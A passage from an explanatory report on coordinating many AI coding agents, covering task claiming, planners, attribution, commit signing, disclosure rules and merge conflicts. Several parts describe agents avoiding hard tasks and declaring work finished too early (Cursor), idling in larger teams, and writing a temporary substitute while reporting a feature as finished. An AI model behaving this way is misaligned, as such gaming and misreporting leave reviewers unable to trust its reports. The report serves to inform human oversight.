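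Each agent worked in its own container (an isolated environment on a computer) with its own clone of the repository. The agents had no planner and no channel for messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation made the second one choose another. After finishing a task, an agent merged in everyone else's changes, pushed the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

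This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, because each agent could take a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small program, such as the database SQLite.

Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck because it was one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have. A claim file could keep two agents off the same named task, but it didn't help here because the work wasn't divided into separate tasks.

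Carlini solved this by dividing the kernel using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel ran, the fault wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

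Other projects can use the same method if they have a trusted older version. A company that is replacing its payment system could swap in one new module at a time and give each agent a different module to test. A team building a new product has to write independent tests first, which may take more effort than dividing up the tasks. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents.

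Even when agents claimed tasks properly, they could still damage the rest of the code. Towards the end of the project, they often broke existing functions when they added new ones, until Carlini set up continuous integration with stricter checks. They also kept writing new versions of functions that already existed, so one agent had the job of merging duplicates. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never verified themselves.

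### From locks to planners at Cursor

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first attempt at letting agents claim tasks. Agents of equal rank chose tasks from one shared file, which they had to lock before updating. Some held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Carlini's compiler project probably fared better because its agents created a separate file for each claim, whereas Cursor's agents all waited for the same one.

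Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. A team with this problem would see many commits but little progress on hard tasks. Newer tools have some of these coordination features built in. For example, Claude Code's agent teams have file locks and a task list that tracks which tasks depend on others, according to Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra*.

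The split into planners and workers that Cursor used for its browser worked better. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Workers don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes its task, it reports to its planner what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns.

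Cursor tried several designs before reaching its final system. A version with a fixed plan had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, one agent planned, supervised, merged and did some of the coding, but it stopped handing out tasks and declared the work finished too early. The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. In an interview with Willison, Lin gave higher figures for the browser project, about 2,000 agents at once and thousands of commits an hour.

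Cursor achieved this speed partly by relaxing its checks. When every commit had to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the system, because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Lin therefore accepts a small, steady number of errors and suggests that an agent regularly clean up a snapshot of the code on a separate branch before release. Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that had checked quality and resolved conflicts, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

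This makes it hard for people to review individual changes. Reviewing one hour's output at one minute per commit would take almost 17 hours, and some of those commits would contain faults that another agent was already fixing. People can still check the goal and the plan, which is probably worth the time because the agents followed bad instructions as closely as good ones. Cursor's first simple browser ended up with a design that couldn't grow into a full one, and Lin blames the original specification.

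### When agents compete for the same queue

Agents working on separate files can still get in each other's way if they share test machines or a release deadline. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with four users who each wanted a faulty pull request repaired and merged before a release. The agents shared one or two test machines and didn't have time to merge everything.

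One coordinator working for all four users achieved 92% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 93% with Claude Sonnet 5. Four separate agents that could comment on each other's pull requests achieved 81% and 78%, respectively, and rarely merged the most valuable changes first. When the researchers gave everyone the release manager's priorities and added a lead agent that dropped the last pull request, both models reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities and no lead. The researchers used only three scenarios, with five runs of each for the version with a lead, but a written order of priority takes little effort to write, so it is still worth trying.

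Agents in larger teams may also leave the work to others. In a related test with a shared computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size.

Announcing a hierarchy may not be enough. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups got a list of roles and others had an agent designated as chief executive, but neither made much difference. At Cursor, the software passed tasks from planners to workers, which may be why the hierarchy worked there.

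The choice of model mattered more in Anthropic's experiment. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because the agents rarely edited each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. When agents keep to their own files, it is easier to see who did what, but several agents can solve the same problem without anyone noticing. All the games were poor, so a high merge rate is weak evidence that the agents divided the work well.

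### Working in one live copy

A team can also let agents edit the same files at the same time, as people do in an online document. AgentRoom merges their edits within two seconds using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure that brings every copy to the same text without losing any edits. A CRDT can't make the edits compatible, so if two agents insert clashing versions of a function, both stay in the file and the program no longer compiles.

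AgentRoom adds tools for claiming files, announcing progress and checking who is doing what. An agent gets an error if it tries to claim a file that another agent holds. The claims are advisory, so an agent can still correct an urgent mistake in another agent's file.

Cho and Lee tested these parts separately. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a financial ledger of at least 15 files, and the same model then scored the quality from 0 to 1:

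| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, design and coding in sequence | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents in separate folders | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents, shared files only | 0.575 | 11 |
| Two agents, shared files and instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
| Two agents, shared files, instructions and coordination tools | 0.669 | 14 |

Two agents that only shared files did little better than one agent. Adding the coordination tools brought the largest gain within the shared workspace, but there were so few runs that this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the full system and separate folders is statistically clear, but it isn't a fair test of worktrees because of how the researchers merged the folders. When both agents had written the same file, they kept the newer version and silently discarded the other, whereas Git would have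 reported a conflict.

The best-supported benefit of pairing agents is that pairs abandoned fewer runs. Across three models and four tasks, lone agents abandoned 31% of runs, typically after writing a skeleton in a single file, while pairs abandoned 5%. The average score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

Agents also seem to claim work more reliably through a claim tool than through ordinary messages. One of the two runs that used messages failed because both agents announced their claims at the same time and neither noticed the clash. All seven runs with the claim tool succeeded. A live workspace also makes oversight harder because it removes the separate branch where a reviewer can normally see what one agent did.

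### How far the small tests apply to large projects

CooperBench and the two-programmer study exaggerate how often agents clash, because the researchers chose tasks that need coordination. Mediratta and colleagues say their results don't predict how common such conflicts are. Most of the shop's tasks on a given morning are probably unrelated. But forty agents form 780 pairs, so even if 1% of pairs clash, the shop has about eight clashes.

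Carlini and Lin showed with their large projects that many agents can build something substantial together, but neither reports a controlled comparison with a single agent or another way of dividing the work on the same budget. Compilers and browsers also have detailed public specifications and plenty of existing software to test against, whereas an online shop's rules about who may see an invoice might be unwritten and known only to a few employees.

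CooperBench tested models from 2025, and newer ones will probably handle some of this better, as the differences in Anthropic's game experiment suggest. But the two-programmer study found a similar gap with much newer models, and even a more capable agent can't take into account a request it has never seen.

For now, a team would do best to give overlapping requests to one agent, even when the requests come from different people. If three engineers all want changes to the permission check, one agent can make all three, and a reviewer can read them together. The other agents can work in parallel in their own copies of the codebase, provided they are told the exact names of anything that is about to change.

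## Recording which agent changed what, and for whom

Some of the agents' work will be wrong, however well the team divides it. Suppose a customer of the online shop downloads someone else's invoice. The engineer who investigates needs to know which agent wrote the download code, what instructions it had, and who asked for the feature. Attribution links a line of code to these facts. The team has to record them while the agents are working, because most are hard to reconstruct later.

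### What a commit proves

A Git commit contains a snapshot of the files, a message, and a pointer to the previous commit. It also records a name, email address, and time for both the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who added it to the history. Git computes the commit's identifier by running all of this through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Because each commit includes the identifier of the one before, altering an old commit changes the identifiers of all later ones. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest identifier can detect the alteration.

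But Git copies the names from a settings file, where anyone can enter any name, and doesn't check them. An agent on an engineer's laptop uses the engineer's settings unless someone changes them, so its commits carry the engineer's name.

When agents commit under developers' credentials, most of a project can be mislabeled as human work without anyone intending to deceive. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models made all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. The other 1,990 appeared to be entirely the work of people, largely because early agent sessions had inherited the Git credentials of the developers' machines. The team later set up separate agent accounts.

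*Between the Commits* (2026) reports a similar gap in 205 repositories from a dataset of recorded agent sessions. Developers had used agents in all of them, yet 57.1% had no commits marked as AI-authored. A commit history that names no agents is therefore poor evidence that no agent worked there. The figure doesn't measure how much agent code went unmarked, because half the repositories had eight or fewer recorded sessions and some sessions may not have led to a commit.

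A cryptographic signature covers the whole commit, including its author field and message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that someone with the matching private key signed exactly that commit. But the signature doesn't show who wrote the code, which model they used, or whether anyone read it. An agent with access to an engineer's private key can produce validly signed commits in that engineer's name.

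Signing works best if each agent has its own key, held by a separate service that signs on the agent's behalf. The agent then can't copy the key or sign as another agent. If one of a company's forty agents misbehaves, the company can cancel that agent's key without stopping the others.

### A complete record

Even a correctly signed commit contains too little to explain a fault. A fuller record for the invoice feature might look like this, with invented names and numbers:

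| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 7c41e9a, signed with agent 17's key | Git and the signing service |
| Agent | Agent 17, session 88213 | The service that starts agents |
| Model | Model X, version 4.1, with version 88 of the shop's standing instructions | The service that starts agents |
| Person who asked | Ines Ferro | The task tracker |
| Original request | "Let customers download their own invoices as PDFs." | The task tracker |
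| Lead agent | Planner 2 | The service that starts agents |
| Instruction passed on | "Add a PDF download for invoices." | The log of messages between agents |
| Session log | Every command, file edit and result, with a hash of the whole log | A logging service that agents can't edit |
| Tests | Run 5512 on 7c41e9a: 412 passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped | Continuous integration |
| Approver | Tomas Weil, who approved 7c41e9a at 14:20 | The code-hosting service |

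The record shows how this fault arose. Ferro asked for customers to get "their own" invoices, but the lead agent dropped those words, and agent 17 followed the instructions it was given. If only the original request were on file, an engineer would probably blame agent 17 and might spend a day rechecking its other work, even though the lead agent's other tasks are the ones that need checking.

The tests and the approval refer to a specific commit because an agent might add more code afterwards. The model field needs an exact version so that the shop can find every change made by a version later found to be faulty. The agent supplies none of the entries, which matters if it is careless or under suspicion.

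A team should also check that its records are complete. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects whose commits were supposed to name the agent and the specification behind each change. The researchers measured what share of agent commits fell within two hours of a recorded session, and checked whether each specification was in the repository before the commit that named it. Some students named a part of the system instead of a file, so the researchers had to match words to find the right document. A company can avoid this matching by having software fill in a task number.

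### How the trail gets lost

Engineers usually start with "git blame", a command that shows the last commit to change each line of a file and that commit's author. If agent 17 writes a faulty permission check, several routine events can make git blame show a different commit or author.

If all forty agents commit through one account called "shop-bot", every line they write shows the same author. Recording the product name instead wouldn't help much. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked at 580,913 pairs of agent pull requests open at the same time in the same repository. In 99.5% of the pairs, both requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex.

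Squashing, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one when a team merges it, removes more detail. Many teams do it to keep the history short. If agent 17 wrote the download code, agent 22 added tests and an engineer corrected the date format, the main branch gets a single commit with one author. GitHub can list the others as co-authors, but the commit doesn't record who wrote which lines. The original signatures don't carry over either, because each covers only the commit it was made for. A team that squashes should store the original commits and their identifiers with the record.

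Automatic formatting changes the spacing or line breaks of thousands of lines at once, and git blame then names whoever ran the formatter. To avoid this, a team can list formatting commits for git blame to ignore. But if an agent reformats a file and changes its logic in the same commit, ignoring that commit can hide the logic change too.

Git doesn't record that a file has moved, but infers it from how similar the old and new files are. Git blame follows a file that was renamed without many edits, but it can miss the file's earlier history if an agent renames and rewrites it in one commit. If an agent moves only part of a file, such as a permission check, into another file, git blame attributes those lines to that agent unless an engineer turns on an option that searches other files for the same lines.

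Copying is harder to trace. Agent 31 finds agent 17's faulty check and writes a similar one for order histories, with different variable names. Git blame correctly shows that agent 31 added those lines but doesn't show that the mistake began with agent 17, and the search for identical lines fails because the names differ. The session log can still show that agent 31 opened agent 17's file just before writing its own version.

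### Guessing the author from style

If the record is missing, a company might try to recognise an agent's work by its style. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that did this for whole pull requests. One predicted which of five known agents had written a pull request, and the other separated agents' pull requests from people's after removing the agents' names. The second study tested its method on equal numbers of each, which makes the task easier than in most repositories, where agents' work is rarer.

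Horikawa and colleagues tried the same with individual commits, using 7.8 million of them from 1,226 repositories. They removed the agents' signatures, meaning account names and lines such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", and trained programs to tell agent commits from human ones. Given a random commit of each kind, the best program would rate the agent's as more agent-like about 86% of the time. But only 5.9% of the commits in the test came from agents, so at best about a third of the flagged commits had carried an agent's signature.

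The true figure may be somewhat better, since some commits labeled "human" were probably unsigned agent work. Still, most of the signal came from the length of the message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people, and a one-line instruction to write short messages might remove much of that difference. Accuracy for GitHub's Copilot also fell sharply within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried the standard text that GitHub adds when squashing.

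Style can help a team decide which unlabelled commits to look at first, but it's a poor basis for accusing anyone. Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over an 8,770-line change to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed the change as probably AI-generated, the contributor said AI had only autocompleted code, and the available evidence couldn't show who was right. The researchers advise the makers of coding agents to record authorship at commit time.

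### Where to keep the record

The most common place to record the agent is a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message with a label and a value. "Co-authored-by" comes from GitHub, which displays the named account as a second author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists other forms, including "Generated by: Claude". Agents also vary the capitalization, so *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) ignored case when searching for trailers.

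Commit trailers are part of every copy of the repository, and a signature on the commit covers them too. They can't record an approval given after the commit, and they are easy to leave out. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, Cursor lets them turn it off, and Copilot's default setting in one popular editor changed in three consecutive releases.

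Pull request labels make it easy to sort a queue, and the company with the "2×" mandate used one to mark AI-written changes. But a label covers the whole pull request, not each commit, and it is stored on the hosting service rather than in the commit history.

Git can also attach notes to a commit without changing its identifier, so software can add the test results and the approver later. But by default, Git doesn't copy notes when someone clones the repository, and anyone with write access can usually replace them. An event log takes more work to set up but can record what happened before there was a commit.

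For most companies, it makes sense to put the agent's name and the task number in a short commit trailer and keep the full record in a database that agents can't edit. An engineer can then use the trailer to get from a line of code to the record in a few seconds.

### grite, a log of what happens before a pull request

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) presents grite, an open-source program that keeps such an event log. Agents use it as a shared task list. Each time an agent creates, claims, comments on or closes a task, grite adds an entry with the agent's identity, the time and the kind of action. Each entry's identifier is a hash of its contents, so an edited entry no longer matches its identifier. Someone could compute a new hash for a forged entry, but grite can also sign entries, which makes forgery much harder.

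Grite stores the log in the Git repository, apart from the source files, and syncs it through ordinary Git commands without a central server. Agents claim tasks with leases that expire after a set time, so a crashed agent doesn't hold a task indefinitely. Grite merges the agents' copies of the log using a CRDT, the kind of data structure that AgentRoom uses for shared files. In Sarkar's tests, copies that had received the same entries always ended up identical, regardless of the order in which the entries arrived. When two agents each added a label to the same task, grite kept both labels, whereas a simple file-based task list silently lost one.

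Sarkar then compared three arrangements with up to 32 agents. Some agents picked tasks freely, others had to claim a task first, and others also checked a shared record of finished tasks. With 32 agents, the averages were:

| Measure | No coordination | Claims only | Claims and shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions that repeated finished work | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Different tasks finished per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |
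| Conflicting edits to task records | 410 | 138 | 48 |

Claims alone didn't prevent most of the repeated work. They stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but an agent can still claim a task that another has already finished.

The drop to 0% is less impressive because the "agents" were simple scripts working on abstract tasks, and in the third arrangement their instructions were to skip anything already finished. Real agents may ignore both the claims and the record, and grite can't force them to comply. Sarkar, who built grite, acknowledges that the effect sizes will differ for real agents.

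The log's usefulness as evidence depends less on those numbers. In a separate run with heavy competition for tasks, Sarkar searched the log for particular failures. With claims only, it contained 128 cases of lock starvation, in which an agent repeatedly failed to get a task because others held it, and 180 cases of repeated work, compared with 36 without any coordination. There were also more conflicting edits with claims only than with no coordination (192 versus 104). The main experiment found the reverse, so the effect of claims on conflicts evidently depends on the conditions.

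Pull requests don't show starvation or conflicting edits, and they show only some of the repeated work. A refused claim never becomes a commit, and when two agents race to finish the same task, only the winner's change remains. A manager who saw eight merged changes would not know that several agents had spent the morning waiting or redoing each other's work. grite's exported log has no fields for the model version or the person who requested the change, so a team would need to link its entries to the fuller record.

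### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

Many open-source projects have asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories, 118 of which had AI policies. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement.

The Linux kernel adopted a detailed rule for recording AI use and dropped it in less than a year. The first version of its *AI Coding Assistants* guidelines asked for an "Assisted-by" trailer with the tool's name and the model's version. In July 2026, the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping this requirement because many people didn't comply, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the names didn't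 matter as long as there was a "signal" that someone had used a model (quoted in Koolstra, 2026).

Others blamed ignorance or the difficulty of enforcement. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, found that many contributors didn't know the rule. Another developer pointed out that people can deny using AI and no one can prove otherwise. The project first tried a shorter trailer, "Assisted-by: LLM". When Corbet proposed it, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had done, such as "design, codegen, tests". Reviewers would have learned more from that than from the model's name.

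*Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (Linuxiac, 2026) reported that by October about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming version carried the trailer, though developers believed AI use was much wider. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal too. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, and by November it was gone from the kernel's guidelines.

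Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) rather than in the permanent history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell later whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. That is a real loss, although trailers were already unreliable for this purpose because only one commit in ten had one.

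The kernel's experience is good evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, but weaker evidence of what a company can do. Kernel maintainers accept patches from people whose computers they can't inspect, while the shop runs its own agents and can record every session automatically. A plain "AI was used" label would also be nearly useless to the shop, because most of its commits would have one.

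### Why an agent's own summary is weak evidence

Reading the pull request description is the quickest way to learn what an agent did, but an agent that misunderstood its task is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its description. For example, Agent 17 could truthfully write "adds PDF download for invoices, all tests pass" without saying whose invoices can be downloaded.

Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found more inconsistencies between messages and code when language models rewrote the code. Rahman and colleagues warn that a polished description and generated tests can leave reviewers unsure about unusual cases and about who will maintain the code.

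Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. At the shop, an agent that can't find the file listing customers' permissions might write a temporary substitute and describe the feature as finished without mentioning it. The diff would show the substitute, but a reviewer with only ten minutes might mistake it for the real file.

To prevent this, the kernel's guidelines instruct AI assistants to state explicitly what they couldn't build, test or reproduce. The instruction is worth copying, but it works only if the agent follows it. A reviewer can check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the CI record and look for failed commands in the session log. Software could handle the routine part of that check by listing every failed command beside the description.

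Asking another model to summarise the log brings back some of the same problem. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a team that linked readable session logs to each development task. The AI-written summaries of those logs shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. The team suggests standing instructions to preserve the key decisions and prompts. It is safer to keep the complete log as well, and to use the summary to find the right place in it.

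### Who answers for a change

Most existing rules hold a person responsible, usually the one who directed the agent or submitted its work. The kernel's guidelines forbid AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. *Bridging the Gap* likewise treats the person directing the agent as the author, no matter how little of the code that person typed. This keeps the author separate from the checker, as the team's nuclear quality standard requires.

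The requester is a natural choice to answer for a change because that person knows what it was for and chose to start it. This argument weakens as the number of agents grows. Someone who starts a dozen sessions in a morning can't know all twelve changes well, and someone who gives a goal to a lead agent may never see the instructions that the worker agents receive. But requesters who can't answer for that many changes can start fewer.

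Approvers are the last people who can stop a fault, and holding them responsible gives them a reason to read carefully. But this also lets requesters pass the burden of careless work to their colleagues. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Before putting effort into an AI-written pull request, the practitioners wanted a clear explanation, evidence of testing and an identifiable owner for the code after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the author's work as well.

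The agents' operator is the team that chooses their models, permissions and standing instructions. It has a smaller part in any one change than the requester or approver, but its choices affect every change. If one default setting makes forty agents commit under the wrong names, no requester or approver can correct that setting.

The rule "you land it, you own it" makes whoever merges a change responsible for all of it. It is easy to remember but leaves out the operator. It seems better to hold each person responsible for what they controlled. In the invoice case, Ferro wrote a correct request but still owns the feature and has to get it repaired. Weil approved code that let anyone download any invoice, and should have caught that by comparing the code with the original request. The operator has to find out why the planner dropped two words from the request, since it may have shortened other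 requests that week.

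## Merging changes made at the same time

Software does most of the merging. Someone who approves two pull requests has read each diff but not the combined program, so even a careful reviewer can miss faults that arise only when the changes are combined.

### How Git combines two versions

Git uses three-way merging, which compares three versions of each file: the two versions to combine and their common ancestor, the last version that both branches share. Suppose agents 17 and 22 start from the same commit and both edit a five-line settings file:

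| Setting | Common ancestor | Agent 17 | Agent 22 | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices per page | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Currency | USD | USD | USD | USD |
| Payment retries | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Logo | logo.png | logo.png | logo.png | logo.png |
| Timeout in seconds | 30 | 10 | 60 | Conflict |

Git finds the ancestor by following the pointers back from both branches until they meet. It then works out which lines each agent has changed since. Only agent 17 changed the number of invoices per page, so Git takes 50. Only agent 22 changed the retries, so Git takes 5. If both agents had made the same edit, Git would have taken it once. But they changed the timeout in different ways, so Git marks both versions in the file for someone else to choose between.

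Git needs the ancestor to determine which agent changed the number. Comparing the two branches alone would show only that one has 50 and the other has 20.

Git merges changes by comparing text, without analyzing what the code does. It reports a conflict when one agent corrects a typo in a comment that another has reworded, even though the difference hardly matters. It also merges contradictory changes without a warning if they are in different files.

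### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

Xu and colleagues divide conflicts into three layers, and a merge has to get through each layer before the next kind can appear.

The timeout is a textual conflict, because both agents rewrote the same line:

```
timeout = 10    // agent 17
timeout = 60    // agent 22
```

Git catches this kind itself. It also reports a conflict when one agent edits a file that the other has deleted.

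In a build conflict, the text merges but the program no longer compiles or pass its static checks, which examine code without running it. Here agent 17 adds a required time zone to a function, while agent 22 calls the function in the old way from another file:

```
function formatDate(date: Date, zone: string) { ... }    // agent 17
const label = formatDate(invoice.date);                  // agent 22
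```

A compiler or type checker catches this in seconds. In a language without one, the fault may stay hidden until the program runs that line.

In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles and does the wrong thing. Suppose the function below used to return a customer's newest invoice first. Agent 17 reverses the order, and agent 22 takes the first invoice in the list to be the latest:

```
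function listInvoices(c) { return oldestFirst(c.invoices); }    // agent 17
const latest = listInvoices(customer)[0];                       // agent 22
```

Customers now see their oldest invoice under the heading "latest". The merge produces no Git conflict or compiler error, so only a test or a person can catch the bug. The test has to run on the merged code, because agent 22's tests passed on its own branch, where the newest invoice still came first. The test also needs a customer with at least two invoices.

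### How often agents' pull requests conflict

The largest count covers only textual conflicts. In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried merging 107,026 agent pull requests from GitHub into their base branches, usually the main branch. For closed pull requests, they rebuilt the base branch as it was at closing. They found that 27.67% of the pull requests conflicted with their base. The median conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files, but a few very large ones raised the average to 540 lines inside conflict markers.

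That rate doesn't apply to agents' pull requests in general, because Ogenrwot and Businge left out those that had already merged, keeping 142,652 of 932,791. If none of the excluded pull requests was in conflict when it merged, about 4% of the total ended up in conflict. The share that hit a conflict at some point is probably higher, since pull request authors may have fixed some before merging. In earlier research that Ogenrwot and Businge cite, merge conflicts accounted for only about 1.1% of rejected agent pull requests, so many of these conflicts may have appeared after people had lost interest in the change.

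Conflicts were more common in larger changes. The rate was about 9.9% for pull requests with a median of two changed lines, and nearly 30% for those with a median of 25. It also varied by agent, from 15.4% for GitHub's Copilot to 32.3% for OpenAI's Codex. The comparison between agents is shaky, because when projects quickly merge an agent's clean pull requests, mostly its problematic ones remain in the sample.

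A team running forty agents also needs to know how often two open pull requests conflict. Xu and colleagues studied this in 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 projects and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. The share rose to 93.3% when they included pull requests open within a day of each other.

They then replayed merges between 716 pairs of pull requests that had been open at the same time. Pairs from the same agent product conflicted in 19.8% of cases (119 of 601), and pairs from different products in 41.7% (48 of 115).

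Many of these conflicts involved whole files. In 26.8% of the reported conflicts, one pull request had edited a file that the other deleted, and in another 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Most of the conflicted files (84.4%) contained source code, though people often expect conflicts in the lists of outside libraries that a project uses, since many changes touch them.

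### A weaker case against mixing agents

A later reanalysis by the same three researchers weakens the case for treating the 41.7% as a reason for a company to buy all its agents from one vendor (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*).

Projects that use several agent products may be busier than other projects, for example, and so have more conflicts whichever agents they use. The reanalysis therefore compared same-agent and cross-agent pairs within the same 60 projects. The same-agent pair conflicted in 17 projects (28.3%) and the cross-agent pair in 26 (43.3%).

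In most of the 60 projects, both pairs conflicted or neither did. Only the cross-agent pair conflicted in 15 projects, and only the same-agent pair in six. If mixing agents made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 7.8% of the time (p = 0.078), which is above the usual 5% threshold. Subramanian and colleagues also estimated that 37.4% of cross-agent pairs would conflict if each product kept its usual conflict rate, not far below the 41.7% observed. They no longer claim that mixing vendors makes conflicts more likely. Mixing agents could still have a real effect, since 60 projects is a small sample and cross-agent pairs did conflict more often.

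The 19.8% shouldn't be applied to all 780 pairs among the shop's forty agents either, because the sample took one pair per project in each group, so a project with two agent pull requests counted as much as one with thousands. In a much larger set of 577,045 pairs, only 7.38% changed any of the same files. At that rate, about 58 of the shop's pairs would share a file, and in a third of those the only shared files would be documentation, configuration or similar files.

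The main limitation of these studies is that they cover only agents' pull requests, so they can't show whether agents' changes conflict more often than changes of the same size made by people in the same projects and months. The replays also checked only for textual conflicts, without compiling or testing the merged code, so the counts leave out semantic conflicts, which are the most likely to reach customers.

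### Conflicts in files that only one agent edited

Comparing the lists of files that agents have edited can miss many conflicts. In the reanalysis, 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%) were between pull requests with no edited file in common.

Suppose agent 17 starts on Monday and edits the price list. On Tuesday, an engineer merges a different edit to the same lines into the main branch. Agent 22 starts from the main branch on Wednesday, so its branch includes Tuesday's edit even though the agent never opens the price list. When Git merges the two agents' branches, it compares both with the version agent 17 started from, finds two different edits to the same lines and reports a conflict.

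To confirm this explanation, Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild the 79 pairs with both agents starting from the same version. They managed it for 48, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Some of the original conflicts may have occurred only because the branches were old. Agent 17 in the example would also conflict with the main branch, even without agent 22, and the data don't show how often that happened. Keeping branches up to date would prevent such conflicts.

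A model that gets only the file lists also misses most conflicts between pull requests that have no files in common. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified only two of these 79 conflicts, compared with 92% of the conflicts between pull requests that shared a file.

There is little reason to predict textual conflicts, because Git can try a merge in memory without changing any files. The median trial took 0.02 seconds, so the shop could check all 780 pairs in about 16 seconds. Even at half a second each, which was slower than 95% of the trials, the check would take six and a half minutes.

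Prediction may be worthwhile when checking each pair takes a long time. Building and testing every pair at 20 minutes each would take 260 hours of machine time. A simple statistical model used each branch's history to rank the pairs by risk, and the riskiest third contained 81% of the textual conflicts. Building and testing only that third would take about 87 hours. The ranking has not been tested on build and semantic conflicts.

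A team could avoid all simultaneous changes by having agents work one at a time, but in a simulation based on 97 projects, this made the median project take 167% longer. Delaying only the tasks that seemed likely to touch the same files removed about 92% of the overlaps and made the work take 65% longer. Planners that assign files before the agents start also reduce overlaps but slow the work.

### Merge queues and batches

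A merge queue takes approved changes in order, combines each one with the latest main branch, runs the tests on the result, and merges the change if they pass. It catches build conflicts and any semantic conflicts the tests cover.

If a test run takes 20 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, at most 72 changes can merge in a day. The shop's agents open 120 pull requests a day, so if people approved them all, the queue would grow by 48 every day.

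One remedy is to test later changes before earlier ones have merged. The queue tests the first change on one machine, the first two together on a second, the first three on a third, and so on. If every run passes, all the changes can merge after 20 minutes. But if the first change fails, the queue has to repeat all the other runs without it, because they all included it.

The remedy that needs fewer test runs is batching, in which the queue combines several changes and tests them once. If each change fails independently with probability f, a batch of n changes passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For eight changes that each have a 5% chance of failing, this is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

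The other 34% of batches contain at least one faulty change, and the queue has to find it. Suppose it retests the changes one by one, each on top of those that have already passed. The average number of test runs per change is then:

1/n + 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The first term is each change's share of the batch run, and the rest is the chance that it needs a run of its own. With f at 5% and one test run at a time, the results are:

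| Batch size | Chance that the batch passes | Test runs per change | Changes tested per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.00 | 72 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.43 | 169 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.46 | 156 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.69 | 104 |

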